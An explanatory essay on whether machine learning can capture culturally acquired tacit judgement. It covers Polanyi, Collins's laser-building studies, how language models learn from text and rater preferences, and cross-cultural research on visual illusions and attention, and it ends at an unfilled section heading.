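# Can machine learning capture tacit judgement that people acquire from their culture?

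## What is tacit judgement, and what would count as capturing it?

Tacit judgement is the ability to judge cases in ways one's community accepts, by standards one cannot fully state. People use it to decide whether a joke is rude, a proof is elegant, an objection is relevant or a stranger's theory is worth spending time on. They learn it mostly from other people, by growing up among them or working beside them. Philosophers and sociologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, usually under the name of tacit knowledge. The subject now has practical importance because engineers build machine learning systems by fitting them to large amounts of what people have written, chosen and rated, all of which is a product of human judgement. It is an open question whether these systems acquire the judgement itself or only reproduce its results in familiar cases.

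At a funeral, an old friend of the dead man ends his eulogy with "and he still owes me twenty pounds", and the mourners laugh, including the widow. An hour later, over sandwiches, a cousin says the same words to the widow, and the people around her look at their plates. Nearly everyone present would agree that the cousin was tactless and the friend was not, but they would struggle to explain why. Some might say "You don't bring up money at a funeral", but the friend did that too. Others might mention timing, or tone, or that the cousin "meant it". Each of these reasons has some truth in it, but a newcomer from another country could not use them to judge the next ten remarks, and the mourners did not consult them before wincing.

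### Attending from and attending to

The classic account of such cases comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. He began *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or a mistaken idea, of how she keeps her balance. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argued that she also knows how to make the small movements that riding consists of, since she makes them, even though she cannot say what they are.

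Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. Someone who performs a skill or recognises a thing attends to the whole while relying on an awareness of the many particulars that make it up. He called awareness of the whole focal and awareness of the particulars subsidiary. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) added that people attend *from* the particulars *to* what they jointly mean. For example, someone feeling his way with a stick in the dark at first notices the jerks against his palm. With practice he stops noticing them and feels the far end of the stick touching things.

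On this account, the mourners rely on the cousin's voice, the hour, the widow's face and what they know of the family, but they attend to the tactlessness of what he said. Focusing on the clues themselves disrupts this. Similarly, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can find himself unable to play, and the word "table" loses its meaning when someone repeats it twenty times while attending to the lips and tongue. This is probably one reason why the mourners explain themselves so badly. To answer the question, they have to turn their attention from the remark to the clues, and a tone of voice considered by itself doesn't convey the tactlessness.

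Polanyi used the recognition of faces to illustrate tacit judgement. The British police of his day built likenesses from witnesses' memories using a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, but the composite was only one clue among others. Even a photograph can leave out what a witness relies on to recognise someone. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of his suspected accomplice, Gold, he hesitated. He recognised Gold only when they showed him a film of Gold walking.

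In Polanyi's sense, judgement can be tacit without being unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling his body but cannot explain the principles that keep him upright. In other cases, people cannot report the clues they respond to at all. Polanyi could point to an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when questioned. Another psychologist, C. W. Eriksen, disputed the finding but accepted it in 1960. The experiment is narrow and far removed from cultural judgement, but the experimenters could name the clue because they had chosen it, so a clue that the person judging cannot report may still be discoverable by someone else.

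Polanyi granted as much for skills. Motion studies can pick out some of the movements in a performance, and he himself supplied a formula for staying on a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α should steer into a curve on that side, with a radius *r* that depends on her speed *v*:

*r* ∝ *v*² / α

When a cyclist steers along a curve to keep her balance, the curve can be four times as wide at twice the speed, and must be half as wide at twice the tilt. Nobody learns to ride by learning this formula. Polanyi argued that it is of no use to a rider until it has become part of what she does without thinking, as the text of a driving manual does when a learner becomes a driver. He went further and held that all explicit knowledge (knowledge people have put into words, formulas or programs for others to use) depends on somebody's tacit grasp of how to apply it.

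Polanyi made a related point about teaching, which bears directly on machines that learn from examples. He argued that teachers can pass on skills and trained perception without being able to tell what they know. The teacher points at instances, and the pupil has to discover by her own effort what they have in common, which the teacher was unable to tell her. Medical students, for example, struggle for weeks with X-rays of the lung before they see the shapes in them.

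### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

Polanyi's slogan is vague. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, asks whether "cannot tell" means at this moment, all at once, or ever. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) addressed this problem by classifying tacit knowledge according to what keeps it from being explicit.

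Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could state but that has not been stated, because of secrecy, oversight or people's circumstances. Perhaps the cousin and the dead man had fallen out over a loan. The whole family knows this but a stranger does not, and anyone in the family could explain it in one sentence. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that there is no deep reason why such knowledge is tacit, and that often the person who has it does not realise that anyone needs to be told.

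Somatic tacit knowledge consists of bodily skills, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. It stays tacit because of the limits of the human body. A person cannot react fast enough to ride by following Polanyi's formula for balancing, but Collins thinks a robot might.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and individuals acquire it by taking part in the group's life. The rules of a language are one example. Another is riding a bicycle in traffic, which requires not only balance but also knowing what other road users will expect and tolerate, and this varies from place to place. Collins also gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but only a society of bread-eaters settles how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but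 that there is no foreseeable way to do so with collective knowledge. He does not rule out that a future science could change this by explaining social life.

The verdict on the cousin draws on all three kinds, but it is mostly collective, since what counts as tactless differs between communities and generations. Collins stresses that the kinds are usually mixed and feel alike to learners, because each seems to require contact with people who already know. His first study shows how easily one kind can be mistaken for another.

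Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories that were trying to build a transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and a considerable literature soon followed. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but Collins found no one who had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a place with a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or through someone who went to work or study there for a time. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed.

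In a 2021 interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins described what the papers had left out. A circuit diagram shows a line joining a capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but it doesn't specify how long that lead should be. The capacitor is big and heavy, so builders working from the diagram stood it on the bench, which made the lead too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current. A TEA laser needs an electrical pulse so short that no arc has time to form, so with the long lead it would not lase. Builders who had visited a group with a working laser mounted the capacitor close to the electrode on a complicated metal frame, because that was how the other group had done it. Their lasers worked, although in the early days they did not necessarily know that the length of the lead mattered.

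Once somebody had worked out the role of inductance, they could explain it to others in a sentence. That makes this knowledge relational, and Collins later said that much of what the laser builders had learned from one another was relational too. Secrecy also limited what they shared, and one scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth.

The usual retelling omits that attempts after a visit often failed too. One British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser and never got it to run. Laboratories also copied features that did not matter. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one receiving laboratory found impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail,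 and both succeeded completely. Contact passed on essential and accidental features together, and for a while nobody could tell them apart.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether the builders who copied the short lead knew anything. Their leads were short because the originals were short, and no one was responding to the length. Collins dismisses this worry because, he says, a person who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not he knows how he does it. That seems right about the cyclist, who corrects for every bump, but it is less convincing about the copyists. A builder who had to rearrange the apparatus to fit a smaller room would not have known to keep the lead short.

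Written instructions sometimes also name what matters without specifying how much of it is needed. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes a Moscow team that measured how slowly the ringing of a sapphire crystal dies away. Western laboratories could not reproduce the figures for about twenty years, until a Glasgow group did so in 1999 after the two teams exchanged visits. The Russians had already published that the thread holding the crystal needs a film of fat, such as pork fat, but there is no vocabulary for the right amount. Too much grease makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. The visitor from Moscow would grease the thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow scientists adopted the ear method after finding by trial and error whose skin was suitable.

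### How a model learns from people

The Glasgow group could watch the man at work, but a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, learns mostly from what people have recorded. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that it therefore misses the talk within a group through which people become members. What a model learns from the records depends on how developers use them.

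A neural network is a very large formula containing, in current language models, billions of adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers using examples, without anyone writing in a rule about, say, funerals. For each example, the program measures how far the network's output is from the wanted one and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training methods differ in where the wanted output comes from, and so in which traces of human judgement the numbers fit.

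At first, the model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in something a person wrote. It gives every candidate a probability, and the training program assigns a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Suppose a novel contains "When he mentioned the money, the room went", followed by "quiet". To give "quiet" a high probability, and to do as well across thousands of other scenes, the model's parameters have to reflect something about which remarks make rooms go quiet. Text is full of such judgement, in reactions, apologies, gossip and letters to advice columns. It contains less of what people left unwritten because everyone present could see it, and it may name the pork fat in a dish but omit the amount. It also comes from many different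 communities. Because the penalty favours likely words over good ones, the model is trained to predict a tactless continuation wherever people tend to write one.

Developers then usually train the model further on choices. A rater reads two replies to the same request, say two letters of condolence, and picks the better one. From many such picks a second network, the reward model, learns to give each letter a score *r*. A common assumption ties the scores to the choices like this:

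P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance that raters pick A, and a lead of 2 means they should pick A about 88 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and a further round trains the language model to produce replies that score highly.

This comes close to Polanyi's teacher pointing at instances. The rater can draw on everything she knows without justifying her choice, but she gives only the verdict. She may have preferred letter A for its restraint, but A may also have been shorter, and one choice doesn't show which feature mattered. If the letters that raters prefer are usually shorter, length will predict their choices nearly as well as restraint does. A surface cue is a feature that accompanies the right verdict in the training data but doesn't make it right. The precise machining of the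 laser electrodes was a similar kind of cue.

The formula also hides why raters disagree. If 60 raters in 100 prefer letter A, its lead settles at about 0.4, whether all 100 found the choice close or 60 come from a community where A is plainly right and 40 from one where A is plainly wrong.

When people can put some of their standards into words, developers can use a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. The model produces several attempts, a person or another model scores each against the list, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A rubric for remarks at funerals might say that the speaker should acknowledge the loss, leave out money and not dwell on his own troubles. Unlike a bare choice, a rubric gives reasons, but only those that somebody managed to state, and a grader following the rule about money would mark down the friend's joke. Applying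 the rubric also takes judgement. To decide whether a speaker "dwells" on his troubles, the grader must already have a sense of how much is too much, as Polanyi would have expected. If the grader is a model, that sense has to come from its own training.

A program can score some kinds of work by running code or comparing an answer with the known one. Such automatic checks convey almost no tacit judgement beyond somebody's decision about what was worth checking. Their advantage is that a system can practise against them millions of times with no person involved, but nobody has written such a check for tact.

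### Match, transfer and same basis

The claim that a model has captured a judgement may mean that it agrees with people on familiar cases (match), that it agrees with them on new kinds of case (transfer), or that it bases its judgements on the same things people do (same basis). These three claims need different evidence.

Match is the easiest to test. Researchers could collect two thousand remarks from funerals, ask mourners to rate them, train a system on most of the ratings and test it on the rest. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because if nine remarks in ten are harmless, a system that calls every remark harmless will agree with the mourners nine times in ten. A fairer test is whether the system agrees with a mourner as often as another mourner does, especially on the remarks that made somebody wince.

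Now suppose that in this collection nearly every mention of money happened to be tactless. A system that leaned on money would do well on the held-out remarks, which came from the same pile. It would then condemn the friend's eulogy. It would go wrong all evening at the wake of a bookmaker whose family swap stories about his debts, and it would pass "you'll have so much more room now", said kindly to a widow in her kitchen. That is match without transfer. The system is in the position of the laboratory that copied the metal frame, with a working laser and nothing to go on when the capacitor has to stand somewhere else. A test of transfer therefore needs cases in which the likely surface cues and the right verdict come apart. It also needs cases on which members of the community agree among themselves, because people misjudge unfamiliar funerals too. (Philosophers dispute whether past examples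 can ever fix what the right verdict on a new case is.)

Suppose a system gets the eulogy, the bookmaker and the kitchen right. It has clearly learned more than to treat money as a bad sign. It may be responding to the remark's effect on the widow, roughly as the mourners do. Or it may have learned how writers handle such scenes, in which a hurtful remark tends to come with lowered eyes and a change of subject. As long as writers mark as hurtful the remarks that do hurt people, both bases produce the same verdicts, on new cases as well as old. Transfer therefore makes cruder surface cues unlikely, but it doesn't show which of these two bases the system uses.

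The shock experiment suggests that researchers can compare the basis of the system's verdicts with that of the mourners', even though the mourners cannot state theirs. Researchers can change the speaker, the hour or the tone one at a time, and see whether the system's verdict shifts where the mourners' verdicts do. If it does, that would be good evidence that both respond to the same features of the scene.

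Collins refuses to credit animals or machines with knowledge, however well they perform, because they do not share human social life. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* gives a different reason for similar caution, distinguishing a task from a person's grasp of it. A machine may type as fast as any typist, but its speed doesn't show how the typist knows where the keys are.

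## Does culture shape what people see and how they interpret it?

To tell whether a machine judges on the same basis as the mourners, we need to know what the mourners base their judgement on, and two people at the same funeral may not even see the same thing. Suppose a visitor from another country is standing beside the widow when the cousin makes his remark, and afterwards the visitor doesn't mention anything wrong. Her upbringing could explain this in four ways. She might perceive the widow's face differently and not see the mouth tighten. She might perceive faces as the locals do but have been looking at the cousin. She might see the mouth tighten and take it for grief. Or she might understand what happened but say nothing because people in her country don't mention such things.

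Culture might change the percept (how a thing looks), what people attend to, how they interpret an ambiguous scene, or what they report. Researchers can collect only reports, counting choices and button presses as reports, and must infer the rest. Much of the argument in this field is about whether a difference in reports comes from perception, attention, interpretation or the reporting itself.

The visitor may have learned where to look from her parents' glances and comments, or she may have learned it from her surroundings without anybody showing her anything. Only the first is cultural transmission in the strict sense. Buildings are products of a culture too, but a child could learn their shapes without any contact with the builders, and perhaps a machine with a camera could as well.

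### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The most famous evidence that culture affects what people see involves a figure that the German sociologist Franz Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It shows two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. The fins on one line spread outwards, away from it, while those on the other fold back over it like arrowheads. The line with the outspread fins looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both.

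In *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (1966), Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits described tests of the Müller-Lyer illusion on nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world. Each person looked at 12 versions of the figure, with varying differences in length between the two lines, and said which line was longer. Residents of Evanston, Illinois, were strongly susceptible to the illusion, while San foragers of the Kalahari were barely affected. Segall and his colleagues attributed the difference to how much carpentry people had grown up around. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that outspread fins resemble the far corner of a room and folded fins the near corner of a building. On his account, the visual system enlarges whatever appears further away, so only people who grow up among square corners misjudge the lines.

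McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, argued from these results that experience over the first two decades of life can slowly change how the lines look, so what people see depends partly on where they grew up. They accepted that nobody had shown that people can quickly stop seeing the illusion by learning that the lines are equal in length. Henrich and other colleagues later called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product".

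In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) present five lines of evidence against the claim that the illusion would not exist without something peculiar to certain societies. They think the claim is almost certainly wrong. WEIRD stands for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that supply most of psychology's subjects.

Some animals are also subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion. Santacà and Agrillo trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure. The fish chose the line that looks longer to people. The guppies had grown up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls. If they noticed the tank's corners at all, they knew them only from the inside, yet both kinds of fin affected their choices when the experimenters paired each with a plain line. Pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys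 and bearded dragons have given similar results. Pet dogs in Britain have not, although they live in carpentered surroundings.

Natural scenes contain the same bias. Howe and Purves used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point in images of grass, trees and gentle slopes. They looked for places where the image matched the figure, and checked the physical length of whatever the line corresponded to in the scene. Lines with outspread fins tended to correspond to longer things. The bias was equally strong in images that included buildings. So even if people do learn the illusion from their surroundings, they could learn it in open country as well as in a city.

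The illusion also occurs without straight lines. Semicircles can replace the fins, and an arrangement of nine dots or a row of faces turned towards or away from one another can also produce the effect. Gregory's explanation based on corners does not obviously apply to these versions.

A fourth line of evidence comes from touch. Suzuki and Arashida asked blindfolded people to trace raised versions of the figure with a finger. The line with folded fins had to be about 1.3 times as long as the other before the two felt equal, compared with 1.28 times when people judged by eye. In later work, the people most susceptible to the illusion by eye were also the most susceptible by touch. Corners look like fins only in the flat image the eye receives of a solid world, and a fingertip receives no such image.

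Finally, Gandhi and colleagues tested nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had hardly seen anything because of cataracts that doctors judged to date from birth. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye, the children wore a patch for two days, and the researchers tested them soon after it came off. All nine saw the illusion in every version. Henrich and his colleagues objected that the sample was tiny and the measure crude, and that nobody knew how much the children had seen earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that if the children had been guessing, the chance of all nine picking the line that the illusion favours would have been about 1 in 512, and that sensing light, dark and a little movement is nothing like studying corners. Adults blind from birth also feel a touch version of the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people do.

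The evidence from the children and the blind adults is the hardest to reconcile with the carpentry theory. It shows that people do not need visual experience to have the illusion, but it doesn't rule out that experience alters the illusion's strength. That weaker claim rests on comparisons between societies, and the older comparisons are weak evidence.

Segall and his colleagues acknowledged many of the problems themselves. Some testers weren't sure what their interpreters had told people, and one admitted feeling an urge to correct anyone who gave an unexpected answer. Such influences could have changed what people reported without changing what they saw. The researchers also excluded many participants, more than half in some groups, partly because they had picked the illusion-supporting line every time. If everyone had been included, the Zulu score would have been closer to the Western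 ones.

Susceptibility also matched carpentry only loosely. A single observer at each site filled in a questionnaire about local shapes, and by these accounts only the Zulu and the San lived mainly in round houses. The San were among the least susceptible, but the Zulu were slightly above average even after the exclusions. The Bété of the Ivory Coast, who had rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows, ranked near the bottom with the San. W. H. R. Rivers had already reported in 1905 that the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the forests of southern India, experienced the illusion more strongly than the English.

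Some later comparisons show modest differences in how strongly illusions affect people from different cultures. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* reports an experiment in which children adjusted one part of a figure until it seemed to match another. Their errors, averaged over four illusions including the Müller-Lyer, were 20.1% in urban Germany, 17.7% in urban Japan and 13.9% in rural Cameroon. The illusions worked on all three groups, and differences between the groups accounted for about 15% of the variation among the children. *The Development of Context-Sensitive Attention in Urban and Rural Brazil* describes a similar gap between São Paulo and villages in the Amazon.

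These differences may come from habits of looking rather than from perception itself. In *Testing day*, Mundy (2014) assigned 306 people to groups. One group spent five minutes reporting the large shape in figures built out of smaller shapes, and another spent five minutes reporting the small details. Those who had practised on the large shapes then showed a stronger Müller-Lyer illusion than a control group, and those who had practised on details showed a weaker one. If five minutes of practice can do this, a lifetime's habit of looking at wholes or at parts could produce a difference between societies without any change in how the visual system handles corners.

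### Circles and rectangles

The strongest recent evidence that culture shapes what people see comes from the Coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern that viewers can see either as rows of sunken rectangular panels, like those of a coffered ceiling, or as a set of circles between them. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, a paper by the psychologist Ivan Kroupin and colleagues, reports that 97% of participants from the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw them first. In traditional Himba villages in Namibia, 96% of participants saw only circles or saw them first.

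After each person's first answer, the researchers asked whether they could see any other shapes. *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025), from the Swiss outlet blue News, gives the results in more detail, including those for a third group, in a Namibian town.

| Answer (% of group) | US and UK | Namibian town | Himba villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rectangles | 81 | 2 or less | under 2 |
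| Rectangles, then circles | 17 | 13 | under 3 |
| Circles, then rectangles | 3 | 67 | 48 |
| Only circles | 0 | 19 | 48 |

A habit of reporting only the more familiar shape would not easily explain this pattern. Someone who sees both shapes can name the second when asked, but about half the villagers and four-fifths of the Americans and Britons did not. The researchers link the result to the round huts in the villages and the right angles in cities. One villager who saw circles also said there were "houses" in the picture.

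The groups took the test in different ways, though. Rambler's *Найдена причина устойчивости африканцев к зрительным иллюзиям*, a Russian account of the work, notes that the Americans and Britons answered an online survey, while Kroupin tested people in Namibia himself. Someone filling in a survey at home may not look very hard for a second shape. The size of the image, the viewing distance and the translation of the question could also have affected the answers.

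The comparison between the villages and the town avoids most of these problems, and it shows a much smaller difference. The share who saw circles first falls from 96% in the villages to 86% in the town, and the share who saw only circles falls from 48% to 19%. The town is far closer to the villages than to Britain or America, though reports of the study tend to place it "in between". It is hard to believe that the method of testing alone explains the difference between 86% and 3%. Still, both method and culture changed in that larger contrast. The town also complicates the explanation from buildings, since most people there saw circles first despite living among more rectangular structures. Perhaps what matters is where they spent their childhood, or perhaps the cause is something other than buildings.

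The Coffer figure has another weakness as evidence about what people see. Both shapes are in the drawing, so a group difference may reflect which one people settle on. Amir and Firestone suggest that results with such ambiguous pictures may be effects of attention. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, respond with other kinds of illusion. In the Café wall figure, parallel lines appear to slant, and in the curvature blindness figure, smooth waves look like zigzags. They also used partly covered shapes, which Western viewers see as continuing behind whatever covers them. Rogers (2025), in *Culture literally changes how we see the world*, a news report for *Science*, says that villagers' answers differed overwhelmingly from those of Americans and Britons on four of the six illusions. Most villagers correctly saw the lines as parallel and the curves as smooth waves.

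These results are hard to explain as two readings of an ambiguous picture, so they are better evidence than the Coffer result for a difference in what people see, although the same change of method affects them too. They still don't support the carpentry theory of the Müller-Lyer illusion, because illusions can have different origins. An illusion that guppies share can be innate even if another depends on experience.

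Even if people from different cultures do see things differently, they may not have learned the difference from one another. A 1983 study by Pederson and Wheeler, described in the textbook chapter *Industrialization and susceptibility to optical illusions*, comes closer to separating the influence of physical surroundings from that of the community. It compared Navajo people who grew up in round houses with others who grew up in rectangular ones, and only the second group was susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion. This result favours surroundings as the explanation. But Navajo families who moved into rectangular houses probably changed other things too, such as how much their children went to school, and the total absence of the illusion in the first group is hard to reconcile with the evidence from newly sighted children.

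Schooling, rather than buildings, could explain why some groups are more prone to visual illusions than others. Himba children from remote villages are less prone than urban children to the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. Goldsmiths, University of London, in *Urban living and access to schooling shapes how kids perceive size*, attributes the difference to schooling changing how children look at pictures. Culture would then be passed on by people, through teachers who point at parts of a page. Learning to read does not seem to be the cause. Dolan (2021), in *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*, reports a study in which literacy made no difference to how people perceived illusions of shape and colour. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in *Illusions and Environment*,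 are using twins to separate the effects of genes, early surroundings and present surroundings, but they will not be able to separate the effects of buildings and teaching unless they measure both.

The effect of experience with pictures is clearer when an image is hard to make out. In *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults*, Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2014) used photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white, which at first look like blots. Once most American adults glimpse the original photograph, they see the face or animal in the blots from then on. Adults of the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Amazon with little exposure to modern images, often did not make this switch. The two groups differed in how they interpreted an ambiguous pattern, probably because of the Americans' years of practice with modern images.

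Reading is an example of perception that people undoubtedly learn from others. When odd symbols replace the middle letters of a word, a reader at some distance may seem to see real letters there. Firestone put the same damaged word twice into a sentence about a woman who *went* to the doctor for a *wart*, and readers reported "west" both times. The illusion depends on a script they were taught, but the meaning of the sentence didn't correct it. A culturally acquired way of seeing can thus be as hard to correct as an innate one, and as unaffected by meaning. Amir and Firestone suspect that most real cultural effects on perception are of this marginal kind.

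### What people attend to and mention

Cultural influence is easier to find in what people pick out of a scene. In experiments they began publishing in 2001, Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed animated underwater scenes to students in Japan and the United States and asked them to describe what they had seen. Both groups mentioned the big fish in front about equally often. By Nisbett's account in *The Geography of Thought* (2003), the Japanese students made over 60% more references than the Americans to the background, such as the water, rocks and plants.

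How people describe a scene depends on what they notice and on what they think is worth saying. Masuda and Nisbett later used a task that depends less on what people choose to say. In their 2006 study, Japanese and American observers watched scenes, such as one with a truck on a city street, and reported a change as soon as they noticed it. The Japanese found changes in the background faster than the Americans did. The Americans found changes to the main object faster than changes to the background. Masuda and Nisbett took this as a sign that East Asians attend more to the whole scene and Westerners more to separate objects.

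Replications have supported part of this. In *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, Cao, Carstensen and colleagues (2022) repeated a dozen tasks that had previously shown differences between the two cultures. They did not find the expected difference in most of them, and in two it was reversed. One task that did replicate was describing a picture from memory. In an example from Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, Chinese participants who had seen a red bicycle on a lawn would dwell on the grass, and Americans on the bicycle. There was no strong difference on the Ebbinghaus illusion. Michael Frank, who led the work, observed that the differences that replicated tended to involve putting things into words and slow, effortful reasoning.

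Other replications found similar results. *A Preregistered Examination of Three Visual Cognition Tasks* found little consistent difference between Americans and Asian students in a larger sample than the original studies used. However, the Asian students were living in the United States, which may have reduced any difference. In *When stripes in clothes deceive*, participants from an Eastern and a Western culture saw a dress with horizontal stripes as thinner than a plain one, to a similar extent, even though some of them believed that such stripes make people look wider. People can apparently pass on a belief about how things look without changing what they see.

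Some results point the other way. Hussain Ismail, Wibowo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantically Consistent Scenes Sharpen Perceived Object Representations Across Different Cultures?*, found that a fitting background affected how Malaysian-Chinese participants perceived an object, as expected from earlier work, but found no such effect in White British participants. Differences in holistic or analytic style did not explain the result. The Brazilian study found that city people remembered more of the background than villagers did, but the two groups did not differ in how they described pictures, and people's scores on the various tasks were not consistently correlated. It is therefore unclear whether such habits belong to a single shared framework.

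The most secure finding is about how people describe scenes, which concerns what they report at least as much as what they attend to. That limits what it can show about vision, but it matters for tacit judgement because people absorb a sense of what deserves mention without being able to state it. This sense also has an identifiable route from person to person. *The Communication of Culturally Dominant Modes of Attention from Parents to Children* describes Canadian and Japanese children who watched scenes like Masuda and Nisbett's. When the children described the scenes alone, the two nationalities did not differ at any age tested, although adults reliably differ on this task. The researchers also had children describe scenes with a parent, because they suspected that such conversations teach children which parts of a scene to talk about. They acknowledge that the solitary task may have been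 too hard for young children to reveal a difference, since simpler tasks have revealed some at an early age. But if the habit came from the look of Japanese or Canadian streets, there would be no particular reason for it to appear so late in descriptions.

### Learning to see in a profession

The effects of professional training are easier to separate from those of physical surroundings, because trained and untrained people often live in the same town. If a bacteriologist sees something on a slide that her neighbour doesn't, their home surroundings are unlikely to be the reason.

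Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and microbiologist, built a theory of knowledge on such cases in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935). He called a group of people who exchange ideas a "thought collective" and their shared way of perceiving and thinking a "thought style". He described a thought style as a readiness for directed perception, meaning that members are prepared to see certain forms at once and to pass over others. A beginner at the microscope has only a vague, shifting impression and doesn't know which differences matter. Experienced colleagues tell her what to look at and what to ignore, until she sees the characteristic form immediately. Fleck thought this training also makes her less able to see what contradicts the form.

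Fleck's main example was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis that dates from 1906. By his account, the first experiments detected the disease in the blood of only about 15 to 20% of patients who had it, but the figure later rose to between 70 and 90%. Many workers contributed to the improvement, which didn't come from any single discovery. They adjusted the reagents and their own sense of where to draw the line between a positive and a negative result, and compared notes as they went. Fleck said that even with written procedures, a good serologist relied on a practised touch. Like the builders of Collins's lasers, these workers learned from one another before they could say exactly what they had learned. The laser builders could tell they had succeeded when the laser fired, but the serologists were partly settling what a positive result should look like.

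Thomas Kuhn, who acknowledged a debt to Fleck, gave a more detailed account of how newcomers acquire this kind of perception. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he used "exemplar" to mean a solved problem that a scientific community uses to teach its members. Physics students often report that they understood all of a chapter but cannot do the exercises at the end. Kuhn argued that they know the law but have not yet learned to see which situations it fits.

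Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, is an example. For a falling body at height differences *s*, students have to write it as

*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²

and for a pendulum of length *l* at an angle θ, as

*mg* sin θ = −*ml* d²θ/d*t*²

where *m* is the mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The general law doesn't tell the student to measure along the arc for the pendulum, or to count only the part of the weight that pulls along it. She learns this by working through cases until a new problem strikes her as being like an old one. Kuhn argued that science advances in the same way. Galileo saw that a ball rolling down one slope and up another resembles a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then treated a real, extended pendulum as a collection of Galileo's ideal ones.

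In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974), Kuhn applied the idea outside science, using the example of a small boy at the zoo. The boy's father points to a bird and says it is a swan. The boy tries the word on other birds, and his father corrects him when he calls a goose a swan. By the end of the afternoon, the boy can sort swans, geese and ducks, including birds he has never seen, though neither of them has stated a rule. He has acquired a sense of which birds are alike. Polanyi's teacher also points at instances, but Kuhn's example adds correction, which shows the learner where one kind stops and the next begins.

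Kuhn sometimes made the bolder claim that education partly determines what sensation a given stimulus produces, so that members of different groups may literally see different things. His examples don't establish this, because the physics student's pendulum may look just as it did before, and the boy may have seen the goose perfectly clearly. Fleck's beginner may come to see more because she looks in better places. Neither Kuhn nor Fleck ran experiments that could separate what people perceive from what they attend to or how they interpret it, and the Müller-Lyer evidence suggests that some basic features of vision are present before any education. Their accounts of training don't depend on the bolder claim, though. They require only that members of a community learn from one another where to look and which cases to treat alike.

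### What a learner would have to pick up

The visitor at the funeral can probably see the widow's mouth tighten as well as anyone. To judge the next remark as the locals do, she would first have to learn to glance at the widow when somebody mentions money. She could learn this in person by watching where other people look. A learner who had only written accounts would find out about the glance only if a writer had thought it worth recording, and writers in different cultures may leave out different things.

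She would also need to learn which remarks the locals treat as similar. The friend's joke and the cousin's have the same words, but the locals group the first with affectionate teasing and the second with airing a grievance. A remark about the dead man's terrible driving might belong with either. Like Kuhn's boy, who needed to hear that some birds were not swans, she needs someone to tell her when she is wrong. People at a funeral are usually too polite to do that, so she may have to rely on indirect signs, such as a pause or an offer of food.

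She would also have to learn what to ignore. A local doesn't study the colour of the napkins or count the seconds between remarks, and Fleck's serologists learned to disregard most of what was in the tube. People don't normally tell a newcomer which features don't matter, and most of those features never come up in conversation. Image collections for training machines present a related difficulty. Kroupin and his colleagues point out that the images come largely from cities full of right angles, so a system could learn to expect rectangles without learning anything about which rectangles people care about.

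## Do members of a culture share one hidden framework, or only similar habits?

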